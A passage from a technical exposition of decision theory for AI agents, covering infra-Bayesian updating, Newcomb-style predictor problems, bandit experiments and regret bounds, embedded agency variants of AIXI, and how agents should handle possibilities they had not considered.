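where $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest.

Both worlds start with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. When the lamp lights, P gets a scale of 0.8 and an offset of $0.2 \times 0 = 0$, while Q gets a scale of 0.2 and an offset of $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. The bold action is now worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0 = 0.8$ in P and $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 = 0.8$ in Q. The safe action is worth $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ in P and $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9$ in Q. These are the numbers from the original plan, so the agent still chooses the bold action. Without the offsets, the worst cases would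 be 0 for the bold action and 0.1 for the safe one, and the agent would switch to the safe action.

The last step subtracts one constant and divides by another so that a guaranteed return of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 is worth 1. In this example, it divides every value by 0.8, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the set contains only one distribution, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

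One may object that the agent in world Q gives up a reward of 0.5 for the sake of a 1 that it can no longer receive. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about sunk costs applies here, because the offset records past events. In the agent's defence, the lamp lights only one time in five in Q, so its course of action, judged as a whole, guarantees 0.8 instead of 0.4. This should satisfy a designer, but it gives someone who cares only about what can still happen no reason to give up the 0.5.

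Counterfactual mugging, another puzzle about predictors, raises the same question without any worst case. A predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. After heads, it pays the agent 100 dollars if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. An agent that considers only future payoffs refuses to pay. With the offset, paying is worth $50 - 5 = 45$ and refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays, as it would have planned to do before the toss. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves" this puzzle and Newcomb's problem.

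The agent is less pessimistic than its decision rule suggests. It can give ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses, and it assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open. For example, if it assigns 5 per cent probability to a hypothesis on which everything is lost whatever it does, that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy and so does not affect the agent's choice.

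### How to represent a predictor

A set of distributions doesn't by itself connect a forecast with the agent's policy. If the agent treats the two possible forecasts as two environments, the prizes are:

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The worst case is 0 for one box and 1,000 for both, so a plain worst-case agent takes both.

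*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, part of the original exposition of the theory, solves this with a device called Nirvana. For each policy the agent could have, there is an environment that contains a forecast of that policy. If the agent ever acts against the forecast, it receives an infinite reward, so the worst case never includes a wrong forecast. Taking one box yields 1,000,000 if the forecast is right and infinity if it is wrong, so its worst case is 1,000,000. The worst case for taking both boxes is 1,000, again when the forecast is right, so the agent takes one box.

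The infinite reward is mathematically awkward, so another version instead gives the highest ordinary reward at every later step. This works only if the agent has a fair chance of contradicting a wrong forecast, and soon enough for the reward to matter. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the agent finds the large box empty. Nothing the agent does then can contradict the forecast, which was about what it would do on seeing a full box. It therefore collects no special reward, and the wrong forecast remains a possible worst case. The theory can still represent this problem by directly listing the possible results of each policy, but that form is harder to turn into a practical learning method.

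### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores a finite list of scaled distributions with their offsets, calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a list of candidates, and follows the one with the highest value. The designer can combine hypotheses with probabilities, or without them when there is no basis for assigning any, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. When given a single distribution, the agent made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test problems.

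In one experiment on Knightian uncertainty, the agent repeatedly pulls one of two arms, each of which pays 1 or 0. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process chooses the probabilities again at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It can earn at most 0.3 less per pull than the better arm would, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can earn 0.5 less.

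The comparison favours the new agent because the Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the permitted range would also pull the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here. Even if the first arm gives a reward 70 per cent of the time for a million steps and the second only 40 per cent, the agent still pulls the second. This is sensible only against an opponent who is setting a trap, because otherwise the agent gives up reward it could have had.

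A second experiment left room for learning. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The reported losses fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more, but none for whether the world is risky. The comparison policy for regret knows which world it is in:

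| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

### The price of a guarantee

The last two rows show how much reward an agent can lose by being cautious. If a proportion $r$ of worlds is risky, the higher-reward arm gives $0.7 - 10r$ per pull on average and the other gives 0.3. The two are equal at $r = 0.04$. When only 1 per cent of worlds are risky, an agent that knows which arm is which can expect 60 points from 100 pulls of the higher-reward arm and 30 from the other. The infra-Bayesian agent accepts the 30, giving up half of the expected reward to rule out the catastrophe.

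Any Bayesian who put the risk well above 4 per cent would make the same choice. The worst-case rule protects the designer from a badly mistaken estimate, such as 1 per cent when the truth is 99, but so would a moderately cautious estimate. The rule is most useful when nobody can say whether the risk is nearer to 1 per cent or 10. A designer with good evidence about the risk should give the agent the probabilities, which the infra-Bayesian format allows.

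The experiments cover only problems with finitely many outcomes in which the agent faces the same decision again and again, without changing states. The agent's regret also still grows in proportion to time. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, obtain better guarantees in theory, partly by measuring regret differently. A model $M$ gives each action a set of possible distributions, and an adversary may choose a different member at every step, in response to everything the agent has done. Let $f^M(a)$ be the worst expected reward of action $a$. Regret over $T$ steps is

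$$T \max_a f^M(a) - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

in the least favourable environment that fits the model. In the bandit with unknown probabilities, the best guarantee is 0.4 per step, so always pulling the second arm has no regret by this standard, even if the first arm pays 0.7 throughout.

This would be a lenient test for an agent with only one model, but the bound has to hold for every true model in the agent's collection, and several can be true at once. Suppose the agent also considers a model in which the first arm always has a probability of at least 0.6 of giving a reward. If that model is true, the agent's average reward must approach at least 0.6, so the agent has to discover and use this regularity. Comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight would be stricter, but Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, in some problems of this type, the resulting regret grows exponentially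 with the length of an episode.

The estimation method imitates a prediction market. Each model is a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true model, that bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the contradictions must become rare. An additional bettor bets that rewards will be low. Without it, the market could forever predict a reward of 0.9 for an arm that always gives 0.8, because both values are consistent with a true model in which the arm's reward is at least 0.7.

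The resulting regret grows roughly with the square root of $T$ in two important cases. In the first, where the models have a linear structure with $Z$ dimensions, the bound is proportional to $Z$, compared with $Z^2$ in Kosoy's earlier *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. The second case is an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, in which an adversary influences every transition. Over $T$ episodes, the bound is about

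$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. The new one is still weak for practical purposes. With ten states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 1.6 million episodes have passed. Appel and Kosoy also know of no efficient way to run the algorithm. And because every episode starts afresh, the result does not help an agent that can fall into a permanent trap.

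### The worst case or the whole policy?

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the other. The agent chooses a probability $p$ of taking one box, and a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ reads this probability. The expected reward is

$$10\,\big[\,p(2\alpha - 1) + 1 - \alpha\,\big] + (1 - p)$$

The expected reward rises with $p$, the probability of taking one box, if the predictor's accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and falls if it is below. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box has an expected reward of 9, and always taking both has an expected reward of 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy. The same approach also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and its variant.

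The worst-case rule didn't contribute to this result, because the researchers gave the agent the prizes and the predictor's accuracy. The agent had nothing to learn, and each policy had only one expected value. It succeeded because it compared whole policies, and any agent that maximized the same formula would have done as well. Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent takes one box for the right reason, whereas an evidential agent misunderstands the causal structure. The experiment can't show this, since both agents make the same choice. Counterfactual mugging would distinguish them, because an evidential agent that has seen tails refuses to pay.

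The Nirvana device doesn't depend on pessimism either. An agent that assumed the best would also take one box if a wrong forecast counted as infinitely bad, because that too would exclude wrong forecasts.

If the predictor's accuracy is uncertain, the worst-case rule can do harm. Suppose the agent knows only that $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Always taking one box guarantees an expected payoff of at least 5, and always taking both guarantees at least 2. The worst-case agent instead tosses a fair coin, because this gives the best guarantee, an expected payoff of 5.5 whatever the accuracy. If the accuracy is 0.9, that is 3.5 less than the 9 it would expect from always taking one box. An agent that considered every accuracy in the range equally likely would take one box and expect 7.

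Learners can also evaluate whole policies without infra-Bayesianism. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values to policies and eventually choose the best of those they consider. The drawback is the number of policies. With two actions in each state, there are 1,024 deterministic policies for ten states and more than a billion for thirty. A learner that rates each action in each state needs only 20 or 60 numbers, respectively. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy. For example, other drivers may react to a car's reputation for caution, but its braking distance on a wet road depends only on what it does.

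## AIXI as part of the world it predicts

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice because the agent's program runs on a machine that others can inspect, copy or damage. AIXI has no hypothesis in which it runs on such a machine, because its hypotheses describe everything except the process that chooses its actions. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, and can reason about and change itself.

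### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI can account for the possibility that a motor will break, because this changes what happens after an action, but it can't account for damage to its own way of choosing, because its formula takes a maximum over actions at every future step. Suppose a robot has 100 steps left, and at each step one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0. It can gain an extra 10 by first crossing a magnetic field, which would scramble its memory and make it choose at random from then on. AIXI's formula assigns a value of 110 to crossing and 100 to staying away, but a robot that crosses gets only 60 on average. AIXI could reach the right decision through a false hypothesis, in which the field scrambles its commands on their way to the motors.

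The formula also treats the agent's program as fixed, whereas a real agent may be able to rewrite its program or build a successor. It then has to judge whether the new version will pursue the same goal, even though it cannot predict everything a more capable version will do. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning runs into logical inconsistency, while one that does so without a reason may put off a task forever, as in the procrastination paradox.

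Lastly, none of AIXI's hypotheses can contain another AIXI, and adding hypotheses may not help. Suppose Ann and Bob play a game, and each has a list of strategies that the other might follow. If Ann's best reply to her beliefs is missing from Bob's list, Bob can add it. But this changes Bob's beliefs and perhaps his own best reply, which may now be missing from Ann's list. Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign positive probability to the other players' actual behaviour. This condition is much harder to meet for players who reason about each other than realizability usually is.

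### One distribution for actions and observations

The most direct repair is to let the agent predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent of this kind, called joint AIXI. It uses one universal distribution $\xi_U$, a mixture of hypotheses $\nu_i$ that each predict the whole sequence of actions and observations. After history $h$, it predicts the result $e$ of an action $a$ by

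$$\xi_U(e \mid ha) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

where $w_i$ is the initial weight of $\nu_i$. It then plans with these predictions as AIXI does with its own. In AIXI, only observations and rewards change the weights of the hypotheses. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight if it expected the agent's action. Considering a different action can therefore change what the agent believes about the world, as in evidential decision theory.

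### An environment that copies the agent

Wyeth and Hutter test this agent in a simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. They adapt an earlier theorem on sequence prediction to show that, for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this rule. Infinitely often, it gives the correct reward a probability at least some fixed amount below 1. The probability it gives to the whole series of rewards therefore shrinks to zero.

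Standard AIXI can't fail in this way. If the copying rule has an initial weight of 1/1,000, AIXI's mixture always gives the true series of rewards a probability of at least 1/1,000. It can therefore give the correct reward a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times, because ten such mistakes would reduce the probability of the whole series to $2^{-10} = 1/1{,}024$ or less.

Joint AIXI fails because of semimeasure loss, which means it keeps assigning some probability to no reward coming at all. Wyeth and Hutter show that normalizing the predictions makes the probability of the correct reward approach 1 for every sequence of actions, so joint AIXI learns not to expect the wrong reward. For example, if it gives the correct reward a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.001, normalization raises the 0.4 to about 0.998.

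The agent's actions can sustain this doubt. Suppose one hypothesis treats the actions as fair coin tosses and applies the copying rule forever, while a rival predicts the agent's first ten actions exactly, copies nine of them correctly and then prints nothing. The copying hypothesis starts with 1,000 times the rival's weight. If the agent takes the ten predicted actions, the rival's relative weight rises by a factor of 1,024, and joint AIXI gives about even odds that the tenth reward will never come. When the reward arrives, it refutes the rival, but later actions can favour another program that is about to stop.

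Normalization works for any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, as long as the interaction doesn't end. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

The negative result is limited because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. The harmful sequences can't be computable, because if they were, some program would predict every action and keep copying correctly, and it would eventually outweigh the programs that stop copying. An agent that tossed a fair coin for each action would also learn the rule with probability 1. The best policy in this environment is to choose 1 every time. If joint AIXI settled on that policy, its actions would form a computable sequence and it would learn the rule.

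However, joint AIXI is itself incomputable, so nobody has shown that its actions avoid the harmful sequences in general. *AIXI Agent foundations*, the introduction to a series of essays, predicts that many of AIXI's alleged limitations can be repaired or never arise in practice. The copying result is compatible with this prediction but does not support it.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant whose hypotheses predict actions but gain weight only by predicting observations and rewards. Its mixture assigns any series of rewards at least a fixed fraction of the probability that standard AIXI's mixture assigns it, so the variant learns the copying rule whatever the agent does.

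### Reflective oracles

A more thorough repair includes the agent among the hypotheses it considers. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can answer such questions only about machines weaker than those that use it. A reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, also answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. The questions have the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $p$?"

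The oracle can avoid contradicting itself because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 half of the time. Its probability of outputting 1 is then exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Two players who try to outguess each other at rock-paper-scissors reach a similar solution by choosing at random.

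The hypotheses of Reflective AIXI are all programs with access to such an oracle. The agent can itself run on a machine with the oracle, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain several agents like it. If the rest of the world is also such a program, the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give the true hypothesis a probability above zero, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities. In repeated games where the players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves, a theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer then implies that their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

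Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate the agent ever more closely. But the theory still gives every agent unlimited computing power. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, such agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Reflective oracles therefore solve the problem of reasoning about equally powerful agents, but they don't explain how an agent much smaller than its world should reason about it.

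### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It keeps one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another mixture $\zeta$ over the policies that it might itself be following. At each step, it takes the action

$$a = \arg\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a)$$

where $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, while Self-AIXI asks what it will actually choose. As its self-model learns that it always picks the better action at the next step, its predictions come to include that skill. Planning one step ahead with the improved self-model then has the effect of planning two steps ahead, and so on.

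This process can get stuck. Suppose that each morning a courier can either take a fixed job worth 0.6 or go to a depot and choose between two parcels, one worth 1 and one worth 0. AIXI goes to the depot because it would take the better parcel. If Self-AIXI initially expects to pick either parcel with equal probability, it values the depot at 0.5 and takes the fixed job. It then never sees itself choose a parcel, so it gets no evidence to correct its self-model. A single visit could be enough to correct it if the courier initially considered every rate of choosing the better parcel equally likely. Choosing that parcel once would raise its estimate of the rate to 2/3, making the depot the better option.

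Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the self-model contains the policy the agent follows. Another limits how much worse the agent's self-predicted behaviour may be after actions it doesn't normally take. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove this second assumption by making the agent choose actions at random on a small share of steps. They prove that the agent's expected loss from its current position eventually stays within a small tolerance, which depends on how often it explores. The agent still needs a grain of truth about its environment and itself, which reflective oracles can provide. Like other forms of asymptotic optimality, this guarantee can hold even if exploration has led the agent into a trap.

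### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this independence by making each hypothesis a "universe" that describes the agent and its environment together. The agent updates on both its actions and its observations, as joint AIXI does, but its hypotheses can include universes that contain agents like itself.

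The consequences are clearest in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let $c$ be the probability that the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, and let $x$ be the probability that an unrelated opponent cooperates. The values of the two actions are

$$V_{\text{cooperate}} = 2\,[\,c + (1-c)\,x\,], \qquad V_{\text{defect}} = 1 + 2\,(1-c)\,x$$

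so the agent cooperates when $c$ is above 1/2. Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly, care only about the current round and start with $c = 0.1$. Suppose also that an unrelated opponent who has defected so far would defect again half of the time. Each round in which both defect then doubles the odds that the opponent is a copy, from 1:9 at the start to 16:9 after four rounds. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. An agent that updated only on observations would defect in every round.

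The paper defends a high initial value of $c$ on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. A standard agent could also learn to cooperate if it believed its environment copied its action. But it would be wrong about why the actions match, because the opponent runs the same program and decides independently.

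To obtain a grain of truth, the paper uses either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal mixture over programs that can themselves ask what the mixture predicts. The paper proves that such a mixture exists and that its predictions converge to the truth in every universe that one of these programs can describe. The two devices have different drawbacks:

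- A reflective oracle lets agents plan over an infinite future and start from different priors. But if a program might never print its next symbol, the oracle divides the missing probability between the possible symbols arbitrarily.
- The reflective universal inductor leaves the missing probability out. But a program must fix a limit on its questions before printing each symbol, so agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, and they must all share the same prior.

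Accurate predictions don't guarantee good behaviour. The paper defines a subjective embedded equilibrium as a situation in which every agent acts optimally given its beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. Outside simple repeated games, any set of deterministic policies can form such an equilibrium under suitable beliefs. This is because an agent may expect deviating from its policy to go badly and so never test that belief, as can happen to AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

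The paper's main agent also ignores its self-model when it plans. It considers every possible policy and assumes it could carry out any of them, so it would still value crossing the magnetic field at 110. A version that looks only one step ahead and then relies on its self-model could reach the correct value of 60 if it expected the field to make its choices random.

### Weighing an action one will not take

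An agent that predicts itself well may know what it will do before it has finished deciding. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it is certain that it will take the five. Its expected utility from taking the ten is then

$$E[U \mid \text{ten}] = \frac{\sum_u u\,P(U = u,\ \text{ten})}{P(\text{ten})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

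which is undefined.

An agent that reasons by logical proof may get a definite but wrong answer. Suppose it takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better, and consider the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the five and get 5. The part about the ten would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement is provable. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the five.

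*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids dividing by zero by requiring the agent to give every possible history some positive probability. This makes the expected utility of each action well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose a hardware fault occurs on one occasion in 1,000. A faulty agent takes the ten half of the time and then destroys it, while a healthy agent takes the ten only once in 10,000 times. Given that the agent takes the ten, the probability of a fault is

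$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.83$$

The agent therefore values the ten at only about 1.67 dollars and takes the five. Its prediction that it rarely takes the ten comes true, so the agent has no reason to revise that prediction. An agent that doesn't treat its own action as evidence avoids this mistake, because it values the ten at 9.99 dollars and takes it. But it also defects against its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma, where treating its action as evidence would make cooperation possible.

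Exploration can correct the mistake. If a healthy agent takes the ten at random 1 per cent of the time, the probability of a fault given the ten falls to about 5 per cent, and the ten is worth about 9.50 dollars. The agent must not know in advance when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case. But by exploring, the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. A single random theft may go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but an applicant whose policy is to steal won't get the job.

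The difficulty also grows as the agent learns, because an accurate self-model assigns probabilities approaching zero to actions the agent never takes. Suppose an agent and its copy are both certain to cooperate. To work out what would happen if the agent defected, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers sequences of beliefs that approach this certainty. If the remaining probability always goes to both agents defecting, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, so the agent should cooperate. If it always goes to the agent defecting alone, defecting is worth 3, so the agent should defect. Both sequences approach the same certainty, so the agent's beliefs about what will happen do not determine what it should do.

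For a stricter kind of equilibrium, the paper takes the missing beliefs from a separate distribution over how the agents' policies may be related. Nature or a designer supplies this distribution. That is reasonable for exact copies, since a designer who runs one program on two machines knows that they will choose alike in the same situation. But Demski and Garrabrant leave open how far an agent should treat its choice as settling the choice of a merely similar agent.

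## Possibilities the agent has never thought of

An agent that is smaller than its world can't list everything that might happen in it, so it has to decide with a simplified picture. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), called such a picture a small world. It lumps together many states of the grand world, which distinguishes every state that could matter to the agent. Savage worried that a decision could look sound in the small world but wrong in the grand one.

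In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, by releasing a moth that may eat it. Suppose the moth has a 75 per cent chance of success, and that success has utility 10, failure −2 and doing nothing 0. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of $0.75 \times 10 - 0.25 \times 2 = 7$.

Some details make no difference to this calculation. If the moth succeeds 60 per cent of the time in a drought and 90 per cent of the time otherwise, and the chance of a drought is 50 per cent, its overall chance of success is still 75 per cent. But suppose the moth also has a 40 per cent chance of becoming a pest that eats native plants, which would be a loss of 20. The expected utility of releasing it falls to $7 - 8 = -1$, and the conservationist should do nothing. When Australia released such a moth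 in the 1920s, it destroyed the cactus without becoming a pest, but some other introduced species did harm.

In Savage's theory, an outcome in the small world is a gamble in the grand world. "The moth succeeds" stands for a 60 per cent chance of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of −10, so its utility should be 2. With this correction, and a similar one for failure, calculations in the small world give the right answer. But only someone who has thought of the pest can make the correction. Savage thought that a small world was unlikely to be seriously misleading, but he could not find a practical test for whether one was, and he took this as a reason for caution.

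### Unaware or merely doubtful

Not having thought of something is different from thinking it improbable. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, use the example of the oil price, which briefly fell below zero early in the Covid pandemic. A trader who gives a negative price a probability of one in a million can bet on it, and can raise the probability on hearing that storage tanks are filling up. A trader who has never thought of negative prices can't do either. Bayes' rule only moves probability between prices the trader has already thought of.

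This trader has what Guerdjikova and colleagues call restricted awareness. An agent with coarse awareness instead misses distinctions between possibilities. Someone who thinks about oil prices only in steps of 10 dollars can't express "between 75 and 105 dollars". Their closest options are 80 to 100, which is too narrow, and 70 to 110, which is too wide. Philosophers call it expansion when an agent adds a missing possibility, and refinement when it divides an existing one more finely.

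Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By this definition, early industrialists who had no idea of global warming were unaware of it, and someone who knows what a surprise party is but doesn't think of one at the crucial moment is also unaware of that possibility.

### Keeping the old ratios

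Once the agent thinks of a new possibility, it has to find some probability for it. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they call reverse Bayesianism. If $P$ is the agent's old probability distribution and $P^+$ the new one, then for any two old possibilities $A$ and $B$ that exclude each other and have positive probability,

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

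Suppose a forecaster gives cold rain a probability of 0.4, snow 0.1 and the other weather they have thought of 0.5, and then realizes that it might be misty instead. If mist gets 0.2, the old probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 0.32, 0.08 and 0.4. Cold rain is still four times as likely as snow. If the forecaster later rules out mist, Bayes' rule restores the original numbers. Keeping the old probabilities in proportion doesn't determine how much probability mist should get.

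In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) shows that the rule can go wrong even in simple cases. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. If you give a probability of 0.2 to the singer being this tenant, it seems reasonable to reduce the other two probabilities to 0.4 each, as the rule requires.

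Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge 0.2 and keep heads and the lion equally likely, each falls to 0.4, and the total for tails rises to 0.6. But the coin is fair whichever picture is on the tails side, so heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.3.

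You also had a probability for tails. If you apply the rule to heads and tails as well as to heads and lion, tails and lion must remain equally likely, which leaves no probability for Stonehenge. The same happens in the flat if you compare the landlord with "a tenant" as well as with Bob. In the flat, we want to keep the ratio between the specific possibilities (Bob and the landlord), while with the coin we want to keep the ratio between the general ones (heads and tails). Because the two cases have the same formal structure, no rule that uses only the old probabilities can do both.

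Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes even to possibilities they have not consciously considered. If you had often stayed in Bob's small flat, a second tenant would astonish you. If you were visiting what looked like shared accommodation for the first time, you would be only mildly surprised. This difference must come from something in your mind before the thought of a second tenant occurred to you. The explanation works well for forgotten or overlooked possibilities, but Mahtani does not extend it to radically new concepts. The coin case also has a simpler explanation. You know the coin is fair, which is a fact about its sides and not about their pictures.

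A new possibility can also change how well old hypotheses explain the evidence, and the ratio of their probabilities should then change too. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. Suppose you previously thought friendship nine times as likely as an affair. You put the chance of a secret visit at 50 per cent if they are having an affair and 1 per cent if they are just friends. The odds are now $0.5$ to $9 \times 0.01$, or about 5.6 to 1 in favour of an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your birthday party. If this raises the chance of a secret visit between friends to 10 per cent, the odds become $0.5$ to $0.9$, or 1.8 to 1 in favour of friendship.

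A defender of the rule could say that you first become aware of the party and keep the ratio, and then learn something that changes it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps that could count as learning. They conclude that the ratio should stay the same only when the new possibility is not evidence for one of the two old ones over the other, which nearly turns the rule into a definition. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. The agent first revises its list of possibilities and then extends its probabilities to the new list. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first step before we can state a rule for the second. Pettigrew examined the arguments that philosophers use to justify Bayes' rule and found that they all support the same response to new evidence but different responses to new possibilities.

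### When a causal model fails

An agent may discover that its list of possibilities is incomplete by acting on that list. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study agents with beliefs about cause and effect. They describe cause and effect with a causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from others. An action sets some variables directly. In their main example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expects people to hunt snakes, but they also breed them for the money, and many snakes escape.

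Let $S$ be the number of snakes, on a scale from 0 to 2. Let $H$ and $B$ be 1 if people hunt and breed snakes and 0 if they don't. The governor's equation and the true one are

$$S = 1 - H \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = 1 - H + 2B$$

A bounty makes both $H$ and $B$ equal to 1. The governor's utility is $-2S$, minus 1 if there is a bounty. The governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, and so offers the bounty. The snake population $S$ rises to 2, and the governor's utility is −5.

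The governor was certain of a model in which this can't happen, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a backup belief for every set of causal models that might remain after the evidence rules out the others, including sets that initially had probability 0. The governor then adopts the true model and cancels the bounty.

However, the true model was in the governor's backup beliefs from the start. Halpern and colleagues treat these beliefs as a description of how the agent would react, and the agent need not have them in mind. Their theory therefore represents a change of model without explaining how anyone would think of the new one. If the backup model had the weather as the cause instead, the governor would keep paying for snakes.

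Like the overconfident worker, an agent can hold a false model forever. In another of the paper's examples, a tribe believes that the sun rises only if they perform a ritual before dawn. They have never missed a day, and the sun has always risen.

To give such an agent a reason to experiment, Halpern and colleagues add two numbers: $\xi(a)$, the agent's estimate of the chance that action $a$ produces evidence it can't explain, and $v^*$, the value it places on such a surprise. The value of an action is then

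$$V(a) = \xi(a)\,v^* + \big(1-\xi(a)\big)\,W(a)$$

where $W(a)$ is the value the agent expects, now and later, if nothing inexplicable happens. The agent doesn't need to describe the surprise.

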